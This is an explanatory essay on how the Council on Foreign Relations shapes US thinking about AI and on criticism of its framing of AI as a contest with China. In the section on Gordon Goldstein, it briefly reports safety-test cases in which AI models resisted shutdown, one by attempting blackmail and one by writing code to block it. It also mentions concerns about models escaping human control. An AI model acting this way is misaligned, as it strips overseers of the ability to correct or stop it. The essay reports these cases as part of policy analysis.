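# The Council on Foreign Relations' Influence on US Thinking About AI, and Criticism of Its National-Security Framing

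## What the Council on Foreign Relations is and how its ideas reach policymakers

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American organisation, founded in 1921, that works on US foreign policy. It combines three roles usually held by separate institutions: it is a private membership body with a little over five thousand members, a think tank whose researchers are called fellows, and the publisher of the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Artificial intelligence has become one of its regular subjects. Its fellows brief Congress on AI and on the export of advanced chips, and its members meet to hear about the newest models. Critics object that much of this work treats AI mainly as a contest with China and gives too little attention to the dangers of the technology itself. How much that objection matters depends partly on how widely CFR's ideas reach policymakers and whether they affect policy.

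CFR has no official view on AI. *U.S. Economic Security*, a 2025 CFR task force report, carries the standard notice that the Council "takes no institutional positions on policy issues" and has no affiliation with the US government. Each publication's authors are responsible for its content. Tighter chip controls, for example, are not a CFR position, no matter how many of its fellows support them. CFR still has a good deal of discretion, since it decides whom to hire, which questions deserve a task force and who should chair it.

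"Influence" can mean four things here. Reach means that people read or hear an idea. Access means that decision-makers hear it directly, in a briefing or a meeting. Uptake means that a decision-maker adopts a proposal, for instance by putting it into a bill. Effect means that the result differs from what would have happened anyway. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next, since a senator can attend a briefing and still vote as she had already intended.

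Most of the available numbers concern reach and access, and most come from CFR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but CFR chose what to count and wrote the report for members and donors who like to see results.

### Reach: the magazine and the fellows' writing

*Foreign Affairs* is CFR's best-known channel. By CFR's figures, the magazine's circulation rose to 222,000 in the 2026 fiscal year and its revenue passed $12 million. Buyers outside the United States accounted for 55 percent of newsstand sales, so its readership extends beyond Washington. Group subscriptions, which CFR sells to buyers including universities and government institutions, grew by more than 10 percent for the third year running.

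The magazine's list of authors is probably a better guide to its standing in government than the circulation figure, which does not show how many readers work there. In the same year it published Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security advisor; Antony Blinken, the former secretary of state; Robert Lighthizer, who ran trade policy in the first Trump administration; and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. Officials have a reason to read the magazine because former and future colleagues set out their plans in it.

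By CFR's own count, its fellows also published more than eight hundred articles, op-eds and reports over the year, in outlets that included the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. AI was one of dozens of subjects, which ranged from the war with Iran to the dollar. *The Infinity Machine*, a book by the CFR fellow Sebastian Mallaby about Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, became a *New York Times* best seller. CFR reports that AI assistants send its website only a small share of its visitors but are its fastest-growing source of traffic.

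Publicity for CFR's work sometimes helps its fellows meet policymakers. CFR says press coverage of "Europe's Next Hegemon", a *Foreign Affairs* essay by its fellow Liana Fix, led to a meeting between Fix and Chancellor Merz. That essay was about Germany rather than AI, but one on chips or AI safety could lead to a similar meeting.

### Access: members, officials and briefings

CFR's board of directors elects new members twice a year, using criteria that include expertise, promise and standing among peers. A candidate must be a US citizen or a permanent resident who has applied for citizenship, and needs a nominating letter from a current member and seconding letters from three or four other people. CFR had 5,519 members in June 2026, up from 5,397 a year earlier. It describes them as leading government officials, scholars, executives, journalists, lawyers and nonprofit professionals.

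This procedure favours people whom existing members already know and respect. It also means that many of the people a fellow might hope to persuade already belong to the organisation, so the fellow can reach them easily, but the fellow's influence is hard to trace. If a member who works at the Pentagon agrees with a CFR fellow about AI, either may have convinced the other, or both may have held the view before they met.

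Younger people can join CFR through a separate programme of five-year "term" memberships, for candidates aged 28 to 36. In spring 2026 the programme started a monthly series on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The sessions cover benchmarking, threats from AI, national security applications and China's progress. CFR runs the series jointly with LEAD AI, its programme on using AI in ways that strengthen democratic principles. Any influence from the sessions would be slow and impossible to measure in an annual report, since a lawyer who attends at thirty might be drafting rules for an agency at forty-five.

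CFR also reports nineteen events with current officials over the year and seventeen members of Congress as guests. The officials included Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense, and Darío Gil, the undersecretary of energy for science. CFR says it made a deliberate effort to bring in members of the Trump administration, in line with its practice of dealing with every administration. Officials do most of the talking at public events, though, so the nineteen events are good evidence that CFR can attract powerful people but rather weak evidence that those people left with new ideas.

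Private briefings and congressional testimony let CFR fellows explain their ideas directly to policymakers. Fellows briefed lawmakers or testified on topics including export controls and semiconductor manufacturing, and the national security implications of AI. Executive branch officials also asked them for briefings on AI and emerging technology. CFR doesn't disclose how many briefings covered each topic, who received them or what the fellows recommended, so outsiders can tell that fellows have access to policymakers on AI but not how much.

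CFR gives similar attention to executives and has started a series of dinners for those who oversee AI use at their companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was a keynote speaker at its December 2025 symposium in Menlo Park, California. For AI policy, this outreach may matter as much as CFR's outreach to Congress, since companies make many of the decisions that governments only later regulate.

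### How a task force works

CFR tries to shape policy most deliberately through its Independent Task Forces, bipartisan groups that it convenes to write and sign consensus reports. One example is the 2025 Task Force on Economic Security, which dealt with AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

When it announced the group, CFR asked it to examine how to balance growth and competitiveness against resilience and national security, and when the government should use tools such as export controls, investment screening and tariffs. CFR chose three chairs: Gina Raimondo, secretary of commerce under President Biden; Justin Muzinich, deputy secretary of the treasury in the first Trump administration; and James Taiclet, head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Jonathan Hillman, a CFR senior fellow, became project director.

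CFR's *U.S. Economic Security* web page lists 25 members, including the chairs and Hillman. They are former officials and people from universities, think tanks, and companies such as Dell, Citigroup and JPMorganChase. Nine observers joined the discussions but were not asked to sign. Everyone took part as an individual, so a Citigroup executive's signature does not commit Citigroup.

The group deliberated in private. At the launch event, CFR's president, Michael Froman, said that the report reflected nearly a year of work and that Hillman had drafted it. Members then decided whether to endorse "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", which expressly does not require them to agree with every finding and recommendation. A member who broadly agrees but wants to add or qualify something can attach an additional view, as the economist Laura D'Andrea Tyson did.

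This kind of bipartisan consensus carries some weight because officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations signed the same document, but it is a poor guide to what any one signatory thinks about a particular proposal. The task force is solely responsible for its text, though it had ties to CFR. Muzinich and Taiclet sit on CFR's board, Raimondo is a CFR distinguished fellow, and the drafter and six of the nine observers work there.

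CFR promoted the report by giving Axios an early look, arranging television interviews for Raimondo and Muzinich, and sending the team to Congress, where by CFR's count it briefed nearly thirty members of the House and Senate from both parties. At the launch, Froman said he was "reasonably confident" that this task force would have more impact than one he directed in 1999 on the economy of the Balkans.

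### Uptake: three draft bills

In its annual report, CFR says that after those briefings, several of the task force's recommendations went into draft legislation: the Biomanufacturing Excellence Act, the Independence Investment Fund Act and a committee draft of an Economic Security Bureau Act. This is the report's most specific claim of influence, and outsiders can check much of it.

The Biomanufacturing Excellence Act, which is unrelated to AI, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a national centre, run as a public-private partnership, to improve how companies make biological medicines. The task force had recommended a similar but larger effort, a national network of biomanufacturing hubs with private co-investment.

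The timing weakens the case that CFR's task force report led to the bill. CFR published the report on 12 November 2025, and a group of senators and representatives introduced the bill six days later. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, had published its own plan in April 2025. NSCEB's *Bipartisan Senate and House Members Introduce Legislation to Boost American Biotech Manufacturing* (2025) describes the bill as "inspired by" that plan. The commission's fact sheet, *Biomanufacturing Excellence Act of 2025* (2026), lists eight organisations that endorse the bill, and CFR is not among them.

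U.S. Congress' *Independence Investment Fund Act* (2025) comes closer to AI. It would create a fund within the Treasury to buy stakes in young technology companies that matter to national or economic security. The bill authorises $975.5 million for the fund, sets aside $300 million of that for biotechnology, and names biotechnology as a priority. It does not mention AI, but an AI company could qualify because the bill covers any "critical and emerging technology" on a list that the White House's science council maintains, and that list includes AI. The fund would aim for an average investment of between $1 million and $10 million, which could help a start-up but would make no difference to a company training frontier models.

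This bill also has an earlier source. NSCEB's *Independence Investment Fund Act of 2025* (2025) traces the need for the fund to the commission's April findings on the shortage of patient capital. When the Office of Congressman Pete Sessions (2025), the lead sponsor, announced the bill, it listed five supporters. The commission was first, and CFR was not on the list. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) reported that Ro Khanna, one of the cosponsors, is a member of the commission, so he could have learned of the idea there without a think tank.

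In June 2026, neither House bill had gone further than referral to a committee, according to two online trackers, wtfvote.us' *Biomanufacturing Excellence Act of 2025* and LegiList's *Independence Investment Fund Act*. Supporters then tried to attach both to the annual defence bill. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists them as amendments 451 and 1102 and matches each to a numbered recommendation of the commission. BioCentury's *House committee to vote on China investment and in-licensing restrictions* (2026) puts the total number of amendments submitted at more than 1,100. The House passed the defence bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). However, submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it, and the Senate has to agree to the final text.

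CFR's claim may well be strongest for the remaining bill, the Economic Security Bureau Act. One of the task force's main recommendations, in CFR's summary, was an Economic Security Center at the Department of Commerce to improve coordination, technical expertise and work with the private sector. Judging by its name, the draft bill would probably create something very similar. Such an office could also affect AI more directly than a biomanufacturing centre would, since the Commerce Department administers the controls on advanced chips. But CFR describes the bill only as a committee draft, and no committee appears to have published it, so its text can't be compared with the recommendation.

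CFR's claim that Congress "incorporated" its recommendations is therefore too strong for the two public bills. The bills overlap with the task force's proposals, and the task force may have helped them advance. It worked for most of a year before publishing, and a congressional aide could have heard its ideas in that time. A briefing from a bipartisan group might also have reassured a hesitant cosponsor. The commission has as much interest in claiming credit as CFR does, but it published first, and the lead sponsor of the fund bill named the commission as a supporter.

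### Why effect is hard to show

If Congress creates the investment fund, crediting CFR would require showing that without the task force the fund would have failed, come later, or looked different. That would be hard to prove, because a congressional commission is pushing the same idea. Most cases are even harder because they lack even a public sequence of dates.

The movement of people between CFR and government also makes CFR's influence harder to judge. Raimondo ran the Commerce Department from 2021 to 2025, while it was carrying out the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States, and tightening controls on chip exports to China. She then joined CFR and co-chaired a group that recommended a new centre at the same department. At the launch, she cited the CHIPS Act as proof that the two parties can still work together on such matters. Chris McGuire, who became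 CFR's senior fellow for China and emerging technology in the 2026 fiscal year, had earlier worked on technology policy, including chip controls, at the National Security Council under Biden. When former officials defend at CFR the policies they made in office, the ideas have moved from government to the think tank. If a later administration keeps those policies, CFR may look influential when it has mostly preserved them between administrations.

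The Council can provide a useful service by giving outgoing officials who would otherwise join law firms a platform, a research staff and an audience, so they can keep arguing for the policies they worked on. This kind of influence differs from inventing policies, and it tends to favour ideas that governments have already adopted.

Scholars have argued over CFR's power for half a century, and they have had trouble separating its influence from the government's own thinking. *Imperial Brain Trust* (1977), by Laurence Shoup and William Minter, argues that CFR's study groups, working with the State Department during the Second World War, planned much of the postwar order in the interests of a corporate elite. The cooperation is well documented, but the claim about CFR's influence is more doubtful, because planners who belonged to both institutions could have carried ideas in either direction,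 and the government might have reached similar conclusions on its own.

Independent measures do not settle the matter either. The best-known ranking of think tanks, the University of Pennsylvania's *Global Go To Think Tank Index*, last published in 2021, measured reputation by asking scholars, journalists, officials and others which institutions they rated highly. Counting press citations would measure reach, and counting appearances before congressional committees would measure access. Measuring effect usually requires tracing one proposal at a time, from the first person who made it to the officials who acted on it. The Commerce Department centre would be a good proposal to trace if the committee ever publishes its draft.

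## How CFR's writers describe AI

Critics of CFR's work on AI usually object to its national-security framing. Writers who use this framing describe AI mainly as a source of state power and focus first on how the United States compares with its rivals. They may also discuss accidents or lost jobs, but mostly in terms of whether these help or hurt the American position.

People often confuse the framing with the claim that there is a race. That claim is about how companies and governments behave, and someone can accept it and still think the race is the main danger. The CFR fellow Sebastian Mallaby comes close to this view in *The Infinity Machine*, his book on Google DeepMind. According to RealClearBooks' review *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), he concludes that competition for supremacy in AI has overridden personal commitments to safety.

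The framing also differs from work on the security risks of AI itself, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a virus or one that its operators cannot stop. Those would be threats even in a world with only one country. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can download and use to break into most computer networks. Under the national-security framing, the concern is that China has caught up. Someone worried about the model itself would be just as worried if the company were American.

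The label fits an author whose goal is a lead over China, but it fits poorly when the author sees China mainly as an obstacle to some other goal.

### The 2025 task force and "winning"

The clearest example of the framing is the 2025 report of CFR's Task Force on Economic Security, subtitled *Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies*. The task force's main objective was to "ensure American leadership in foundational technologies", including AI. It defined winning in AI over the next five years as US leadership in every layer of the technology, from data and models to chips, energy and skilled people. Winning also meant holding a dominant share of the world market and slowing the spread of advanced capabilities to adversaries. Every part of this definition compares the United States with others, and a country could meet all of it with models that nobody knew how to control.

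The task force also described a world in which China leads. Chinese companies would collect the profits and spend them on research, while American companies would sell less and have less to invest. Beijing could cut off vital supplies, as it cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010. Censorship and mass surveillance could spread with Chinese products, and Chinese AI in other countries' infrastructure would make espionage and sabotage easier. A Chinese army with better AI could anticipate its enemy's movements and direct its drones faster.

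These dangers are serious, but they all depend on who controls the technology. The task force did recognise that AI can make cyberattacks and autonomous weapons more effective, and that models able to overwhelm current cyber defences already existed. It treated this as a reason for the United States to move faster.

Private investors were already putting about $109 billion a year into American AI, so the task force thought the main near-term risks for AI lay in supply chains. By its figures, the United States depends on China for about 60 percent of the chemicals that go into chips and 30 percent of printed circuit boards. The task force asked for about $3 billion to help build up to fifty American chemical plants, $900 million for five to seven factories that assemble boards for AI servers, and $750 million to extend a tax credit to the substrates that connect chips to boards. It also asked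 for $2.5 billion in loans to help American companies make circuit boards in countries such as India and Malaysia.

The other AI proposals concern the enforcement of export controls. In 2021 American companies made more than 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, had 190 agents and analysts, and only three agents in China and Hong Kong. The CFR task force wanted the bureau to hire technical experts more easily and to fine violators up to twice the revenue from an illegal sale. The largest fine so far, $300 million, was well below the revenue from the sales involved. The task force also wanted a programme to buy foreign hardware and software and take them apart, to learn how advanced rivals' technology was.

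None of these recommendations concerns the safety of models. The teardown programme comes closest, but its staff would look for capabilities and the origin of components, not dangerous behaviour. The task force did not propose testing American models before release, reporting accidents, or paying for research on how to keep AI under control.

The task force's subject was economic security, and it said that leadership in AI would need policies beyond the scope of its study, so its plan for circuit boards could reasonably leave out rogue models. This is a good defence of the recommendations but a weaker one of the definition, because the task force defined winning in AI, not just in AI's supply chains. Its definition could have included models that customers and governments can trust. That would have suited an economic report, since companies struggle to export products that buyers distrust.

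The report ends by advising officials who are considering a market intervention to ask whether the market problem threatens security, whether their tool targets that problem, whether it can work, and whether the benefits outweigh harms such as retaliation, lost innovation and strained alliances. These questions would restrain a careless official. The task force also favoured fewer export controls with heavier penalties, and it admitted that controls can slow an adversary only temporarily. These measures limit how the government competes, but an official could answer every question without considering whether faster competition makes AI more dangerous. In her additional view, Laura D'Andrea Tyson asked for more emphasis on federal funding for basic research, which she said recent budget cuts were damaging.

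An earlier CFR task force, which also included Tyson, had put research funding first. Its 2019 report, *Innovation and National Security*, called for more federal research money, more scientists and engineers, faster adoption of new technology by the military, and closer alliances. The task force wanted the United States to be the predominant power in several technologies, including AI. But it concluded that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it", and it criticised the first Trump administration for "over-weaponizing trade policy".

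By 2025, CFR's new task force had added slowing adversaries to its definition of winning, and it presented its AI proposals as building on President Trump's AI Action Plan. The Biden administration had imposed its chip controls in October 2022, between the two reports, so CFR's task forces seem to have followed government policy on slowing adversaries rather than led it.

### Fellows who start from other questions

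Individual fellows vary much more than the task forces do. Adam Segal, who directed the 2019 report, begins *The AI Balance of Power* with the usual comparison between the United States and China. He writes that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. But he then turns to the companies that own the American share. The federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, a small fraction of what private investors spent, and the leading labs understand their models better than regulators do. If those labs build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, Segal thinks they could use it to launch cyberattacks or invent weapons and seize power themselves. He does not assume that they will build it.

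Segal thinks an American lab could be a threat as well as an asset. He points to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a sign that the government and the labs have no workable balance of power. He still wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, so he recommends that officials build strong relationships with the labs and regulate in ways that support innovation.

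In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an April 2026 article on CFR's website, adjunct senior fellow Gordon Goldstein warned that criminals and terrorists could use AI to design chemical weapons, viruses and cyber weapons, and that models were already deceiving the people who made them. For example, an Anthropic model had tried to use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and OpenAI's o3 had written code to block a shutdown. Both incidents happened in safety tests, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use.

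Goldstein expects political deadlock in Washington to last for years. He therefore wants the AI companies to agree on common tests and reporting rules, pay for an independent research centre, and lead efforts toward a new kind of arms control that might include China. He admits this is "decidedly a long shot". He also calls the American debate about AI security "intellectually moribund", which is close to what CFR's critics say.

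Goldstein closes with Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. They warned that the world cannot learn by trial and error if it gets only one trial. Schmidt was a member of CFR's 2019 task force, and Mundie signed the 2025 report. Fearing a loss of control over AI evidently doesn't prevent someone from signing a plan for leading in it, so the 2025 report may be narrow more because of the question CFR set than because the members were indifferent to that risk.

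In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might escape human control, and said that a slowdown would probably be good if the labs could verify it. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) agreed with the warning but noted that the company had not mentioned China. He thinks that no global pause is possible without Beijing, and that Beijing has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. This is a harsh view of China, but Goldstein worries that China will prevent an agreement, not that it will win the AI race, so the article is not an example of the national-security framing.

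LEAD AI, the CFR programme on AI and democratic principles, falls somewhere in between. The programme's page, *LEAD AI*, opens with "AI deployment is foreign policy." Its staff study what trustworthy use of AI looks like in practice and how such use might set American AI apart from other countries' products. They also study what AI means for national security and what new forms of governance it needs. The programme therefore treats trustworthiness partly as a selling point. That may be a shrewd way to interest executives in safety, but it gives them less reason to care about precautions that customers never notice.

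Kat Duffy, CFR's senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy, contributed to many of the programme's publications. Other publications are more technical, such as an article by Vinh Nguyen (CFR's senior fellow for AI) and Madhulika Srikumar on why nobody can yet monitor AI agents at scale. The MacArthur and Hewlett foundations and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors fund the programme.

### Doubts about the race and the chip bans

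CFR also interviews people who reject the idea of an AI race. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 CFR podcast episode, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said that the United States and China are pursuing different goals. American labs want artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Graylin describes as AI about as smart as the average person. Chinese policy aims to put good-enough AI into as many industries as possible.

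Graylin's best evidence is that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he considers about twice as good as Huawei's. He argues that a government rushing to reach AGI would have bought them. That inference is reasonable, but Beijing might also have refused because it expects a long contest and wants its own chip industry. Graylin himself says that China values technological independence more than a lead of a few months.

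Graylin also disputes the idea that China would never slow down for safety. He says the Chinese authorities have checked more than 700 models before release and hold AI companies liable for harm. Those checks cover political messaging as well as safety. He wants the two countries to set up hotlines, warn each other about weaknesses in banks and power grids, and stop laboratory machines from making dangerous molecules.

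CFR's 2025 task force had also noticed that China was more interested in practical uses of AI than in AGI, and wrote that this could give China an edge in selling cheap products abroad. Graylin takes the same fact as a reason to stop racing. The national-security framing is most visible in this disagreement about why China's approach matters.

Mallaby supported the chip controls in a long 2022 essay for the *Washington Post*, but he later came to doubt them. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 episode of his Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Spillover*, he told his colleague Chris McGuire that his doubts began when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025. Smugglers were getting chips into China, and Chinese companies could legally train their models on American cloud services. Mallaby estimated that Chinese models were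 three to six months behind American ones, but he thought this gap mattered less than how quickly each country put AI to use.

McGuire, defending controls he had worked on, answered that they were limiting how much computing power China could build. He estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. The two were partly measuring different things, since China can have good models and a severe shortage of chips at the same time. They disagreed more sharply about whether the controls had deprived the United States of a chance to work with China on safety. McGuire doubted that such a chance had ever existed.

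By June, Mallaby had gone further. He said in an interview for the *Foreign Affairs* podcast, which CFR rereleased as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, that he was "less focused on having America be ahead of China" than on proliferation. He was most worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off hackers who used their models to attack targets in Mexico, but nobody can recall a model already on a criminal's computer. Mallaby estimated that Chinese labs were eight months behind the frontier, and said that even a fifteen-month lag would leave little time before they released something as dangerous as Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities.

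Mallaby would give up some of the chip controls in return for a joint agreement with China on proliferation, and he wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. He suggested that a somewhat stronger China might make war less likely, because the only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. That would be hard to argue for anyone whose first aim is AI leadership. The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, since governments can count missiles far more easily than they can inspect software. The Wire China reports that Mallaby also made the case for a safety agreement in the *New York Times*, so his dissent has reached well beyond CFR's audience.

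### Arguments in *Foreign Affairs*

Much of the disagreement in *Foreign Affairs* is about how to win the AI race. In "The AI Grand Bargain", Buchanan and Collins (2025) open with an American lead that "might seem unassailable" and promise to explain what the country needs "to Win the Innovation Race". Ben Buchanan had led AI work in the Biden White House. Radha Iyengar Plumb and the CFR fellow Michael Horowitz published "What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race" in April 2025. The 2025 task force cited the essay when noting that small businesses and the federal government had been slow to adopt AI.

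Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum attacked what they called the "singularity delusion", the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent lead. Mallaby told CFR that companies and armies need time, data centres and legal agreements before they can use a new model, so a brilliant model on a lab's server does little to decide the contest between countries. This weakens one popular argument for racing but not the national-security framing, because Mallaby still thinks the contest may be decided by which country puts AI to work across its economy.

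His other essay, "The AI Trilemma", departs further from the national-security framing. He argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation going, and that these aims conflict. The lead over China is then one goal among several, and a government might sensibly give up some of it.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, has defended the chip controls in the magazine. He and Tal Feldman also published an essay there in 2026 on AI strategy under uncertainty. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, they want officials to plan for the most likely future and then test their policies against more dangerous ones. This approach is more cautious than a five-year plan for winning because it accepts that the right policy depends on facts nobody yet knows.

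### What 350 experts expect by 2035

CFR has also surveyed people outside its own staff. Segal, Jessica Brandt and two research associates gathered the views of more than 350 people from around the world for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which CFR published on 30 July 2026. CFR describes the respondents as foreign policy leaders with knowledge of AI, security studies, governance, civil society and law. They are not a random sample of any profession, and AI researchers might have answered differently.

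Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035, and how coherent the rules for it would be. More than 80 percent scored the coherence of the rules below 50, and the average was 32. Respondents split into two camps on capabilities, with only 10 percent near the middle. About 46 percent expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. If the larger camp is right, Mallaby's worry about proliferation becomes more pressing, and an American lead would offer less protection.

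The Council on Foreign Relations also asked survey respondents what might change these forecasts. More than 60 percent thought that a serious accident, or a government takeover of a leading lab, would concentrate capabilities in fewer hands, and 53 percent said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 70 percent thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make the rules more coherent. The two sliders recorded how an accident might redistribute power or push governments into agreement, but not how likely respondents thought an accident was or how many people it might kill.

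## Does putting the lead over China first come at the expense of safety?

Chris McGuire, the CFR fellow who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, believes that a bigger American lead would make AI safer. He thinks China will accept limits on its models only once it has given up hope of catching up. McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, draws heavily on the Cold War. He made the argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026), which CFR published on 24 September, the day Xi Jinping visited the White House.

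McGuire agrees with many advocates of AI safety that the two countries will eventually need an agreement, so that neither fields a model that endangers the public. He also supports talks about risks in the meantime. But he considers a deal on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" under present conditions. His reasoning has four steps:

1. AI leadership is vital to national power, and both governments are right to see it that way.
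2. Both governments therefore rank reducing the risks of AI below leading in it.
3. No past arms-control agreement on a critical technology made the leading state give up its overall advantage, or bound a trailing state that still hoped to win.
4. Washington should therefore first convince Beijing that it cannot catch up, and then negotiate.

Most of McGuire's examples are treaties between equals. SALT II, START and New START set identical caps on the missiles and aircraft that carry strategic nuclear weapons. SALT I, in 1972, froze the number of deployed missiles at a level that favoured the Soviet Union. But it did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was well ahead, so he concludes that the treaty kept the two sides roughly equal.

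McGuire's main example of an unequal treaty is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the Americans had the advantage. McGuire says Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race.

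McGuire had already described how to bring Beijing to a similar decision in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), which he wrote before the two presidents met in Beijing in May. He called for "maximum pressure", in which Washington would stop China from buying American AI chips, renting them through cloud services, smuggling them through other countries, or making its own with American technology. He estimated that this could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Meanwhile, the two governments would hold a dialogue about safety, with export controls off the agenda.

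In a July interview with CFR's president, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire also said he doubted that the United States could fully stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. He said the United States should instead make the rest of their work harder by cutting them off from American computing power.

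McGuire explains well why Beijing is unlikely to sign a binding treaty soon, but he gives weaker grounds for thinking that a wider US lead would change its mind in time.

### How Beijing sees AI

Other specialists share Alvin Wang Graylin's doubt that China's government is racing to reach AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. A state-led push for AGI would also require gathering the country's computing power into one effort, and the government has not done this.

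Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that spreading AI across the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data on particular sectors. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers care less about AGI than about several other AI races, including the race to make models more efficient.

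This evidence counts against the claim that Beijing treats leadership in AI as a matter of survival. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Beijing puts safety second, since a desire for growth can lead a government to neglect the dangers of AI just as easily as a desire to win can.

The situation may also be changing. A few months after the Transformer article, Sheehan (2026) came close to McGuire's starting point in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writing that each country views AI as "critical to the contest for supremacy" and describing an accelerating race to build the most powerful systems.

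Chinese interest in the dangers of AI seems to be growing as well. McGuire argues that Chinese leaders lack the fear that pushed Americans and Russians to negotiate, because they never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that friends from the Biden administration had told him the same. But when he visited Huawei, Ant Group and Hikvision, people brought up AI safety before he did, though what managers tell a visiting author is weak evidence of what the Party thinks.

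Better evidence comes from *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. McGuire expects Beijing's priorities to stay much the same until it loses hope of winning or suffers a great shock. The Party could share the essay's fears and still want to lead, but the essay suggests that the technology itself could change those priorities sooner.

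The best evidence for McGuire's view comes from the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) gives much the same account, as does *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026).

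MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, and want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts next time. Their proposal would help if Beijing misjudged whom to send. But if Beijing mainly wanted chips, its choice of delegation made sense, and it might send a similar one again.

### Agreements without parity

McGuire's historical claim covers only agreements that place real limits on a critical technology, and governments can do useful things without such limits. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline and to ban most nuclear tests. The United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so fear of a disaster seems to have mattered more than parity. McGuire replies that both countries had already conducted many tests. The treaty also let them continue testing underground.

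The United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban underground nuclear tests partly because they disagreed about inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Verifying an AI agreement could be harder, and McGuire thinks it would be impossible today. He expects a wider American lead to help because China would fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. But it is not obvious how a better model would reveal what a company is training inside a closed data centre.

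One of McGuire's own examples suggests another way a deal could come about. The United States had better missile-defence technology than the Soviet Union when it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, but it accepted limits because it expected the Soviets to overwhelm any defence by building more missiles. A government that doubted it could control its next AI models would have a similar reason to accept limits while ahead.

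The clearest recent example of a limited measure is the 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks the statement is sensible but not a template, because he can't name another military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. MacCarthy and Schonander think it could be a model. They argue that each government had its own reasons for the policy and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) proposes extending the same principle to AI-related threats to biosecurity.

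The statement shows that the two countries can agree on some precautions without parity and before China concedes the race. But neither country had to give up anything it wanted, so the statement doesn't disprove McGuire's claim about harder agreements.

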